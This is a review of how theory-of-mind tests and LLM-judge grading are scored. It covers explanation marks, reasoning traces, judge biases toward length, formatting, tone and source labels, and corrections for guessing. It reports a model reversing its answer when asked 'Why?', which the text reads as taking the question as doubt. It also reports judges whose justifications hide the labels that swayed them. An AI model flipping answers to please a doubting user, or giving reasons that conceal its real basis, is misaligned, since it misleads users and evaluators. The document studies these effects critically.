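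- The Strange Stories had been in print for decades, while this version of Imposing Memory was unpublished. Memorisation is probably not the main explanation, though, because the larger instruction-tuned models did about as well on rewritten Strange Stories as on the originals.

The true-or-false format may have been a problem for GPT-3.5. In *ToMChallenges*, Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) put the same questions to models in six formats. Some of their stories followed the Smarties test, in which a container's label doesn't match its contents and the respondent must say what each character expects to find inside. On these stories, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.95 with multiple-choice questions and 0.46 with true-or-false questions. Neither format gave marks for explanations. A similar drop on true-or-false questions could easily have put GPT-3.5 last on Imposing Memory.

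There is also some evidence that GPT-4, at least, did not need the marks for explanations. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Chen and colleagues wrote 201 new stories in the style of the Strange Stories and made the questions multiple-choice. GPT-4 still performed at a near-human level. To measure the effect of explanations directly, a researcher would have to give the same stories to the same children and models, and mark their answers both with and without the explanations.

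Averaging across tests makes such differences harder to see. A short follow-up, also called *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than the children on average across all the tests. That average does not show GPT-3.5's low score on the one test that gave no marks for explanations.

### The same tests in 2026

Two of the 2023 researchers returned to these tests with newer models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning trace switched on and then off. These models are older than the strongest of late 2026, but they already scored close to the maximum. All scored 1.00 on the first-order Sally-Anne test, and all but Grok-3-mini did so on the second-order test. On the Strange Stories,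 they lost marks only on sarcasm and double bluff.

De Haan and colleagues changed the scale from 2023 by removing the separate mark for the answer, although they describe their marking as the same apart from using reasoning traces as explanations where the models displayed them. A response earned two marks if both the result and the reasoning were correct, and none if the reasoning was incorrect. It earned one if the reasoning came close, or if the model later changed its answer and explained the change properly. The researchers then divided the marks by two.

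| Response | Score under the 2023 rule | Score under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, complete reason | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, partly right reason | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 0.33 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, complete reason | 0.67 | 0.50 at most |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 0 | 0 |

The new rule can't explain the improvement since 2023, because a perfect score requires a right answer and a fully acceptable reason under either rule. But the rule does affect intermediate scores. In 2023, a respondent could score 0.67 by getting every answer right and giving only partial reasons. Grok-3-mini scored 0.67 on the second-order test by handling two of three stories perfectly and failing the other. The 2026 study also tested no children, so comparing its scores of 1.00 with the children's 0.45 raises all the earlier difficulties with typing and explaining. Even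 the Imposing Memory scores are no longer comparable, because the researchers now asked "Why?" after the test's true-or-false questions.

What counted as an explanation also differed between models. On the Sally-Anne tests, de Haan and colleagues scored the reasoning traces of R1 and Grok-3-mini and a summary of Claude's trace. GPT-5 revealed too little of its reasoning, and Claude had no trace when its reasoning was off, so in those cases the researchers scored the answer to a follow-up "Why?" instead.

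A reasoning trace can contain several possible reasons, whereas an explanation usually gives one. In one of the Strange Stories, a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and remarks on how clean everything is. In their reasoning, Claude and Grok-3-mini both considered sarcasm, then decided that he hadn't yet noticed the mess. De Haan and colleagues counted this as a partial error. A child who considered sarcasm, rejected it and typed only the final reason would get no credit, because the raters wouldn't see that the child had considered it.

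### When "Why?" changes the answer

A follow-up question also gives the respondent a second chance. In one item, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. The model must say what he believes is inside. With reasoning turned off, Claude answered that he believes the box contains Nike shoes, and added unprompted that the label would override his memory of packing the toys. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude replied, "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys, because Jake had packed them himself and knew his label was false.

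De Haan and colleagues gave this response one mark out of two, or 0.50. It would have scored 0 if they had marked only the first answer, and 1 if they had marked only the final answer. The 2023 rule would give nothing for the first answer and up to two marks for the reason, or 0.67 at most. All four rules are defensible, but they measure different things. The first answer shows what a user would have received, and the final answer shows what the model could work out after a prompt.

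The researchers believe that Claude could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. This is plausible, since the second explanation contains exactly the relevant facts. But people often ask "Why?" when they doubt an answer, and Claude evidently took the question that way. A model that reverses its answer whenever someone seems doubtful would also correct its mistakes, but it would abandon some right answers too. De Haan and colleagues' rule gives the same mark for a change in either direction, so a score of 0.50 doesn't show which happened. A tester could find out by asking "Why?" after every answer and reporting the two kinds of change separately.

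The shoe-box story belongs to a set of modified tasks that de Haan and colleagues wrote to test whether small changes would mislead the models. On its 14 questions, Claude with reasoning on earned full marks for ten and nothing for four, an average of 0.71. With reasoning off, it earned full marks for four, half marks for six and nothing for four, an average of 0.50. Reasoning raised the number of passes from four to ten if half marks count as failures, but made no difference if they count as passes. The apparent benefit of reasoning depends heavily on how much credit a corrected or nearly right response deserves. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them a new ability, which is compatible with either count.

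All the models did badly on the same two modified stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. According to the answer key, Adu will see the flower as soon as he comes back, so he will look on the suitcase. Every model scored 0 on this story. The other story used transparent containers, and GPT-5 got half marks on it while the rest scored 0. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard for a system that can't picture the scene.

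The answer key may partly explain the score of 0. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that people given similarly changed stories also tended to say that the character would look where that character had left the object. A score of 0 therefore shows that a response disagreed with the key, not that the respondent misunderstood Adu. Claude's reasoning is more informative than its score. It called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without considering what he would see on entering the room. Whatever the right answer is, that omission suggests that Claude was following a familiar plot.

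### Other rules for marking open responses

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with adults recruited online. They also used the Strange Stories, but gave no separate mark for an answer. Each response was an explanation, which earned up to two marks depending on how complete it was and whether it referred to the characters' mental states. In one story, Jim is looking for his ping-pong paddle, and his brother Simon, who always lies, says it is under the bed. Respondents must explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. Someone might write "Simon always lies so its the other place". That solves the puzzle, but a strict coder could give it only one mark because it doesn't mention what anyone believes or intends.

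GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the adults on this test. A preference for psychological vocabulary could have contributed, but probably not much, since partial marks were infrequent. Five experimenters marked the responses, and a second person re-marked 20% of the sessions for each test. The two markers agreed on over 95% of these items overall. Agreement was lowest on the Strange Stories, at just over 88% for the responses of people and GPT-3.5. A high score on this test is also hard to interpret because, as Babarczy and colleagues note, the test may draw on a cluster of social and language skills rather than a single ability.

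In Strachan and colleagues' irony test, GPT models occasionally answered "yes" or "no" and then gave an explanation that contradicted the answer. In those cases, the researchers scored the explanation. In the hinting test, respondents explained what a character was hinting at. The original version prompted people again if their first answer was incomplete. Strachan and colleagues removed that prompt, so their scores include no credit for second attempts like Claude's on the shoe box.

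The faux pas test showed that cautious wording can lower a score even when the explanation earns no marks. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The researchers marked only the last question, whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer was "no". GPT-4 scored well below the adults, but only two of the 349 wrong responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 said that the speaker knew. The overwhelming majority of the rest said that the story didn't provide enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly.

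Strachan and colleagues then checked whether their marking rule had affected the result. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) gives the scores under the original rule, which requires right answers to all four questions about each story. The adults' scores fell, mainly because many of them understood the story but said that the speaker had done nothing wrong, since he didn't know. The models' scores hardly changed, and the adults still beat both GPT models. Giving credit for mentioning the right answer as a possibility raised the GPT scores only slightly. This is a good way to report a test with a disputable marking rule, because readers can see that the ranking doesn't depend on it.

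Ma and colleagues had a stricter rule for open answers. A response had to be correct and contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the story, so a model that added an invented detail to a right answer lost the whole mark. They sorted GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on the open-ended Smarties questions into 114 refusals to draw a conclusion and 38 inventions or contradictions of the story. None was a mistake about what a character knew, so these errors are not evidence of poor theory of mind.

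Peer review may not reveal such problems. *Peer Review Information*, the *Nature Human Behaviour* file on Strachan and colleagues' study, contains comments from three reviewers, who asked for altered stories, a model with public weights, separate sessions for each item and a check that the models weren't simply biased towards one answer. The last request was valuable because LLaMA2-70B's advantage over the adults on the faux pas test proved illusory when the researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker probably did know what made the remark offensive. One reviewer agreed with the doubts in ChatGPT's answer about a faux pas story, and only 78% of the adults had given the expected answer to it. But none of the three asked whether the coders knew which responses came from people, or whether fluent explanations earned more credit than clumsy ones with the same content.

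### What to look for in a methods section

- **Share of the marks:** how much of the total depends on the explanation, and whether the researchers also publish the marks for answers alone.
- **Mixed cases:** what a right answer with a bad reason earns, and what a wrong answer with a good reason earns.
- **Source of the explanation:** whether the graders marked a stated reason, a reply to a follow-up question or a reasoning trace, and whether this was the same for every respondent.
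- **Second chances:** whether a respondent could change its answer after "Why?", and whether every respondent had that opportunity.
- **Way of responding:** whether one group typed, spoke or pressed buttons while another produced text effortlessly.
- **Penalties for style:** whether caution, added detail or a lack of psychological vocabulary costs marks.
- **Graders:** how many people marked each response, how often they agreed and whether they knew who or what had written it.
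- **Answer key:** whether people given the same items actually choose the answers that the researchers count as correct.

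## How human and model graders respond to wording

The theory-of-mind studies in the last section did not test whether their graders gave extra marks for good prose. Other researchers have tested how wording affects graders, usually by rewording a response while keeping its content as constant as they could. Wording does affect graders, but the size and direction of the effect depend on who is grading and which feature of the wording changes.

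### Trust, preference and marks

These experiments measure trust (a reader's confidence that an answer is correct), preference (a choice between two responses), and marks (the scores a grader gives to individual responses under a marking rule). An effect on one may not carry over to the others. For example, a reader who can't check an answer may take a long explanation as a sign of competence, but an examiner with the answer key doesn't need to rely on length.

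The evidence on people mostly concerns trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues asked people how confident they were in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations led people to rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. The participants in these studies were users deciding what to believe, not examiners applying a marking rule.

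Experiments on model judges mostly measure preferences, which exaggerate small effects. In the simple model from the first section, a score is the respondent's understanding plus b marks for each unit of wording quality. If two responses have the same content, only wording can make their scores differ, and a judge that would give the better-worded one a hundredth of a mark more will choose it every time. Comparing responses with equal content is therefore a sensitive test of whether b is positive or negative, but a strong preference may reflect a tiny difference in marks.

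### Padding

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether five models preferred longer responses when acting as judges. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) that was meant to add no new facts. The judges saw both and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no overall preference. Soumik also compared identical content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type.

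| Judge | Longer over shorter | Longer over shorter, after step-by-step analysis | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer response, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude mildly preferred the shorter one. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, which may be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be expanded was shorter than the original, so the scores measure a preference for length more than for padding.

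To check whether the judges could recognise useful length, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their original length. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. This result supports the earlier warning against correcting every score for length.

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested newer judges in October 2026 using CALM, a set of bias tests for model judges. The padding test used 500 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo had written two responses with the right answer, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of them with redundant sentences. Every judge had instructions not to let length influence its verdict.

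The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the clearer response. The last column comes from a separate test on 150 of the questions, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

| Judge | Neither padded | Less clear response padded | Clearer response padded | Clearer response made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 71% |
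| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 30% |

As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose either response more often when that response was padded. The five judges from 2026 penalised padding, choosing the clearer response 10 to 19 percentage points less often when GPT-4-Turbo had padded it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded invented citations, while the 2026 judges penalised them.

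The original CALM test padded only the less clear response. A judge that penalizes padding then looks robust, because the penalty favors the clearer response, which the test counts as correct. Lukassen and colleagues discovered the penalty only because they also padded the clearer response. Other studies that pad only the weaker response can't detect such a penalty either.

Penalizing repetition distorts scores in a test of understanding, though it is reasonable when the grader only has to judge which response is better. A respondent who gives the right reason twice understands the story as well as one who gives it once. The penalty also makes results hard to compare across years. If marks follow the same pattern as preferences, a talkative respondent would have scored higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader and would score lower with GPT-6.1 Sol.

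Some recent research still finds a preference for length, partly because it uses small models. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of paired summaries. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same meaning. Adding redundant text to one raised its chance of winning by 4 to 11 percentage points. Rewriting it in a more assertive tone, without changing the facts, had an effect of the same size. However, the measure counts only movement towards the altered summary, so a judge that penalised padding would show no effect. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and the smallest effects could be noise.

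### Clumsy phrasing, tone and formatting

Another result in the "neither padded" column is more relevant to respondents who write badly. Both responses in each pair gave the right answer, and GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to make the weaker one just as factual and complete. The 2026 judges still chose the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time. One pair answers a question about the price of a pen that costs a dollar less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a four-dollar book. The clearer response works through the prices in plain sentences. The other follows the same steps but includes the line "you slash that in half, and boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "dude".

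Lukassen and colleagues count a verdict for the clearer response as correct, which is sensible for a test of general quality. In an arithmetic test, the same verdict would mean that the judge had favored one of two respondents who had shown the same understanding. The judges' instructions listed qualities to consider, such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, but did not mention clarity. However, GPT-4-Turbo was also told to make the weaker response less logically coherent, so in some pairs the reasoning may have been worse as well as the wording.

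Emotional tone had the largest effect. The median 2026 judge chose the clearer response 97% of the time when it had its original wording and 30% of the time after it was rewritten in an emotional tone. Rewriting the weaker response this way changed almost nothing, since the judges already rejected it. Angry rewrites changed the most verdicts and cheerful ones the fewest. One angry rewrite adds up the prices correctly but scolds the reader for having to ask.

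These rewrites probably changed more than tone. Some reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that an emotional rewrite can also make a response less clear. Measuring how much of the fall is due to emotion would require rewrites that keep clarity constant. Still, a teenager who gives a sound but openly angry answer to a question about a bullying story might lose marks for tone.

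Using several judges may not solve the problem, because rewording tends to change their verdicts on the same responses. When one of the 2026 judges changed its verdict after an emotional rewrite, a second judge also changed its verdict in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. When padding was added to the clearer response, the figures were 46% and 10%. A panel would average out random errors but keep much of the shared reaction to wording.

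Formatting also matters, at least to model judges from 2025. In Soumik's experiment, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for maths and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Theory-of-mind explanations give reasons about a story, so testers can't predict from either result how a judge would treat them. The simplest precaution is to stop respondents from using headings and lists, which rarely help in a two-sentence answer.

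People seem to care less about Markdown than some model judges do. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, against 73% to 97% for the four judges with a strong preference. Two annotators are too few to settle this, especially when one is the researcher. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests the choice made little difference to them.

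Earlier work also found differences between human and model judges. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which model judges favoured longer answers more than people did. According to Tapwal and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges penalise expressions of uncertainty, while people don't. A respondent who writes "she probably thinks it's still in the basket" could therefore score lower with a model judge than with a human one. Tapwal and colleagues also cite Wu and Aji's *Style over substance*, which first appeared in 2023, as evidence that model judges prefer eloquent but less accurate answers. Model judges have changed so much since then that this finding is now mainly of historical interest.

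### Judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides evidence that the small model Qwen 3 4B is less influenced by wording when it reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers took pairs in which one response was verifiably worse and had another model make that response wordier. The judge scored 83.48 for consistency with a reasoning trace and 73.86 without one. On the harder chat questions, the scores were 71.89 and 59.45.

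In other results, asking model graders to analyse responses before judging them increased some biases. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's bias towards longer responses rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. The same instruction weakened the preference for Markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tapwal and colleagues asked their judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This increased the effect of padding from 4–11 percentage points to 9–14, and the effect of an assertive tone by about as much.

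The studies may disagree partly because they used "reasoning" to mean different things. Qwen's developers trained it to produce a reasoning trace, while the other two studies prompted a judge to write an analysis. A prompt that asks about completeness may lead the judge to favor longer text, and one that asks about fluency tells it to grade the wording. The Qwen experiment also padded only the worse response, so some of the improvement could come from the judge penalizing padding. Until someone tests the same judges both ways, a tester can't assume that a reasoning judge ignores style.

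Reading a judge's comments does not reliably expose the problem. In the padding experiment, Tapwal and colleagues classed 30% to 55% of the ordinary judges' explanations as matching the planted cue, as when a judge praises redundant text for its detail. Someone reading such a comment would think the judge had found better content. With the list of criteria, the share rose to between 48% and 70%. Making the judges record evidence before scoring lowered both this share and the effect on verdicts.

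In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) varied the labels on answers instead of the wording. The labels affected the model judges' verdicts, but none of the judges' justifications mentioned them. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and attached a false date to each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labelling one answer as a human expert's and the other as from an unknown source had a similar but smaller effect (62% against 44%). In their justifications, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

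This is one reason to hide from graders whether a response came from a person or a model. It also means that a tester who wants to know whether wording affects a grader has to change the wording and see whether the score changes.

### The correct answer trap

A grader can also be too generous for a reason unrelated to style. If the final answer is right, the grader may assume the reasoning is right too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied this error in explanations that school students wrote on Eedi, a mathematics platform. One question is (−8) − (−5). A student might argue that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3. The answer is correct, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8).

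Expert raters had labelled 20,964 responses, and 343 (1.6%) combined a correct answer with a misconception. Imran and Bulathwela tested five models on 61 of these cases and used a separate sample of 500 responses to measure how often the models wrongly reported a misconception in sound work. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance, catching 84% of the hidden misconceptions (95% interval: 72% to 91%) and accepting 94% of the correct answers with sound explanations. Llama 3.1-8B caught just as many misconceptions but accepted only 55% of the sound explanations. T5-small, a much smaller model trained on the platform's own data, accepted 95% of the sound explanations but caught only 57% of the misconceptions.

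These figures correspond to the two shares in the formula from the section on whether an explanation should count. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, s (the share of respondents with sound reasoning whose explanation passes) is 0.94, and f (the share of respondents who rely on lucky shortcuts whose explanation passes) is 0.16. With T5-small, s is almost the same, but f is 0.43. Two testers with different graders could therefore report quite different pass rates for those respondents, even if they used the same answers and marking rule.

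At the natural rate of hidden misconceptions, 1.6% of responses, even Gemini 3 Flash produced about 4.3 false alarms for every real detection. Among 1,000 responses, it would find about 13 of the 16 with a hidden misconception and wrongly flag nearly 60 others. A teacher could check the flagged responses by hand, but deducting marks automatically would mostly penalise students who had no hidden misconception.

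The ratio of false alarms to real detections depends on how often correct answers come from faulty reasoning. In the ConceptARC study, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. At that rate, a grader with Gemini 3 Flash's error rates would raise about one false alarm for every five real detections. Automatic checks of reasoning are thus more useful on tests where shortcuts are common. On Eedi, two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions, because a common mistake happened to give the right number.

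The prompt made a large difference. The 84% came from a prompt that warned the model about correct answers with flawed reasoning. A prompt based on earlier research reached 59% on the same 61 cases. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason more didn't help. Its average success rate across the three kinds of response fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%.

A second check used model-written solutions to competition problems, and every solution contained reasoning errors. Gemini 3 Flash detected the error in 93.5% of the solutions with a wrong final answer and in 83% of those with a right one. This agrees with the physics study described earlier, in which model judges relied heavily on the answer key, and shows that the problem isn't limited to the two school questions.

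Judges do better on CALM's own test of flawed reasoning, in which GPT-4-Turbo replaced the sound reasoning in the clearer response with nonsense but kept the final answer. After allowing for chance, the 2026 judges failed to react in only 2% to 10% of cases, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the nonsense is hard to miss. One rewritten solution derives the price of the magazine from "quantum shopping" and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Real misconceptions look like ordinary reasoning, so the results on students' work are a better guide to how a judge will perform.

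Graders who already believe a misconception may be even more likely to accept it when it is written fluently, since a smooth argument gives them less reason to question it. Imran and Bulathwela's study can't show whether this happens, because they did not compare well-written and badly written misconceptions.

### Marking explanations of other people's minds

The most detailed evidence on model judges in theory-of-mind testing comes from Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*. They gave ten true stories about social situations to 1,733 people aged 13 to 30 and asked them to explain what someone thought or felt. In one story, a woman finds a Halloween attraction painfully loud but is self-conscious about covering her ears. An actor playing a ferryman quietly hands her earplugs without breaking character, and participants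 had to explain why she appreciated that he stayed in character.

The marking guide counts an answer as right if it conveys that the actor helped her without drawing attention to her needs, and it lists many acceptable ways to say so. An answer that mentions only that the actor kept the experience immersive is wrong, however well written. Because each answer is marked either right or wrong, graders have less room to give a small bonus for style than they would on a scale from zero to two.

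Using the full guide, GPT-4o agreed with the human coding on 89.4% of answers. After the researchers trained it further on 500 marked examples, agreement rose to 92.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa is more informative than the raw agreement rate because some of the stories were very hard. Only 16.1% of people answered the fifth story correctly, so a program that marked every answer wrong would agree with the coders about 84% of the time. Before the extra training, GPT-4o agreed with them on 87.3% of answers to that story.

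Two of the four trained human coders had drifted from the marking guide on some stories, so the researchers had the trained GPT-4o model mark those answers again. In six of nine comparisons, the model agreed with the lead coder more closely than the human coder did. But the lead coder reviewed only the answers on which the human coder and the model disagreed, so the check would have missed any fluent but mistaken answer that both had passed.

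Close agreement with human coders also doesn't prove that a scorer follows the story. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two families of much smaller language models, to mark each story's answers without the story, the question or the marking guide. The models' marks still matched the human coding on 90% to 92% of answers. The simplest explanation is that right answers to a given question share ideas and words, such as "embarrassed" or "attention". If so, a respondent who expressed the right idea in unusual words might lose the mark.

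Wang and colleagues did not report whether the model's errors were related to the length, fluency or spelling of the answers. At 92.8% agreement, 7.2% of the model's marks differ from the human coding. If all of those errors favoured the more fluent half of the participants, that half would gain more than 14 percentage points. Errors are very unlikely to be so one-sided, but the published figures don't rule out a smaller bias. They also can't show whether the model and the human coders shared a preference for good prose, because the model was judged against the human marks.

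The study came close to testing wording directly. To create more training data, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase people's answers, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but not the meaning. A human coder then marked 50 paraphrases for each story, and more than 90% received the same mark as the original. That is reassuring, but the researchers don't say whether the other marks mostly rose or fell. Mostly higher marks would suggest that the coder had rewarded GPT-4o's better prose, while changes in both directions would suggest ordinary inconsistency or slight shifts in meaning.

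No published study appears to have isolated the effect of wording on theory-of-mind scores, for either human or model graders. Experiments on other material make such an effect likely, but they don't show how large it would be on these tests. Its direction is also uncertain, because a model's answer may gain marks for being clear and lose them for being long-winded.

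## Scoring answers alone

The most direct way to keep an explanation's wording from affecting a score is to mark only the answer. Deleting the explanation marks from the marking guide is not enough, because a grader who can see an explanation may still react to it, and writing one may change the respondent's answer.

### From response to score

The tester first sets the right answer to each question in a form that anyone can check, such as a place, a number or "yes". *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined how much model judges depend on that answer. Removing the detailed criteria from the marking guide made no measurable difference as long as the official answer stayed in. When the researchers also removed the official answer, the marks rose and became unreliable.

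The tester then separates the answer from the rest of the response before grading. For example, respondents can end with a line in a set format, which a program extracts. *MARO* (2026) shows what can happen without this step. Two versions of a system for answering questions about Korean policy reports gave identical answers to all 100 questions, but the model judge also received a trace of the steps each version had taken. It gave equal marks to 95 of the pairs and favoured the same version in the other five. That version also led a third version by 0.06 marks out of two, but trailed it by 0.01 when the judge later compared them on the answers alone. Neither difference was large enough to show that one version was better.

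The effect can be much larger when the judge has no answer key. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess a small model's answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were right. Qwen3-8B, a small judge, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% with the traces, and its verdicts became more accurate overall, although it also rejected more right answers. So a strong judge without a key can sometimes learn from the reasoning. But a judge with a key only has to compare two short answers, so the reasoning adds a risk and very little information.

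Explanations may still be worth marking, for the reasons given earlier, but their marks belong in a separate column.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 70% means less on a true-or-false test than on a test with four options, because guessing alone earns 50% on the first and 25% on the second. Suppose a share k of the answers come from knowledge and the rest are guesses that succeed with probability c. The accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the usual correction:

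k = (a − c) / (1 − c), or (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 70% becomes 40% on the true-or-false test and 60% on the four-option test. Perfect accuracy stays at 100%, chance becomes zero, and a score below chance becomes negative. Testers should report negative values as they are, since rounding them up to zero would inflate the average.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, used a true-or-false test that suits this correction. They wrote seven short stories, each with ten statements about what the characters think and ten about facts in the story. The statements about thoughts ranged from second to sixth order, where "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. Half the statements of each kind were true. The models tested, all now obsolete, came from Google and OpenAI. The table applies the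 correction to the scores for statements about thoughts.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 77.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| PaLM | 59.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| LaMDA | 50% | 0% |

The correction can't change the ranking of respondents who take the same test, but it makes weak scores easier to interpret. LaMDA scored 50% by responding "true" to every statement, so its score isn't evidence of partial success.

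Correcting for guessing gives a respondent who always picks the same answer a score of zero only if true and false statements are equally common. On the faux pas test, the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know the fact that made the remark offensive, and Strachan and colleagues suspected that LLaMA2-70B scored well because it was biased towards attributing ignorance. The correction can't remove such a bias, because it assumes that respondents without knowledge guess at random. Testers also need items where the speaker did know, and should report accuracy on each kind separately.

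The human score in the table also needs careful interpretation, because Street and colleagues counted the majority's verdict on each statement as the human answer. Each of the 29,259 participants judged one statement. If 60% of the participants judging each statement were right, the human score would be 100%. The table therefore compares each model with a crowd, which usually does better than its typical member. In the journal version, Street and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 reached adult level overall.

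### Multiple choice, exact match and probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but how they present the options can affect the result. Street and colleagues asked whether statements were "true or false" half the time and "false or true" the other half. PaLM favoured "true" for 73.2% of statements with the first wording and 47.1% with the second. GPT-4 and the human participants were hardly affected. Varying the order of the options is a simple precaution that also shows whether a respondent is choosing by position.

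Exact matching leaves much less room for lucky guesses because the respondent has to produce the answer, but it can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Testers can reduce this problem with a program that accepts several formats but still requires the right content. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote such a program for a new set of ConceptARC-style puzzles. It looks for the last valid grid in the response and accepts grids written with spaces, commas or nested lists, but every cell must be right.

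The third method avoids written answers, which leaves no explanation to grade. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can compare the probabilities of the permitted answers. Street and colleagues added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "false", and counted the answer with the larger total as the model's.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, used probabilities for four of the six theory-of-mind tasks in their test battery, EPITOME. In one task, the model had to choose between two continuations of a story. A continuation made of common words may be more probable whatever the story says, so the researchers corrected for how probable each one was without the story:

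score = log P(continuation given the story) − log P(continuation without the story)

EPITOME's indirect request task also shows that similar average scores can hide different patterns of answers. In one example, someone says that it is cold in a room where the heater is broken. The remark may be a request to turn on the heater if the speaker doesn't know it is broken, but it is more likely to be a complaint if they do. The main model, a later version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, favoured "yes, this is a request" every time and scored 50%. People scored 63%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Jones and colleagues point out that people's answers depended on what the speaker knew, while GPT-3's showed no detectable sign of doing so. After the correction for guessing, people score 26% and GPT-3 scores 0%.

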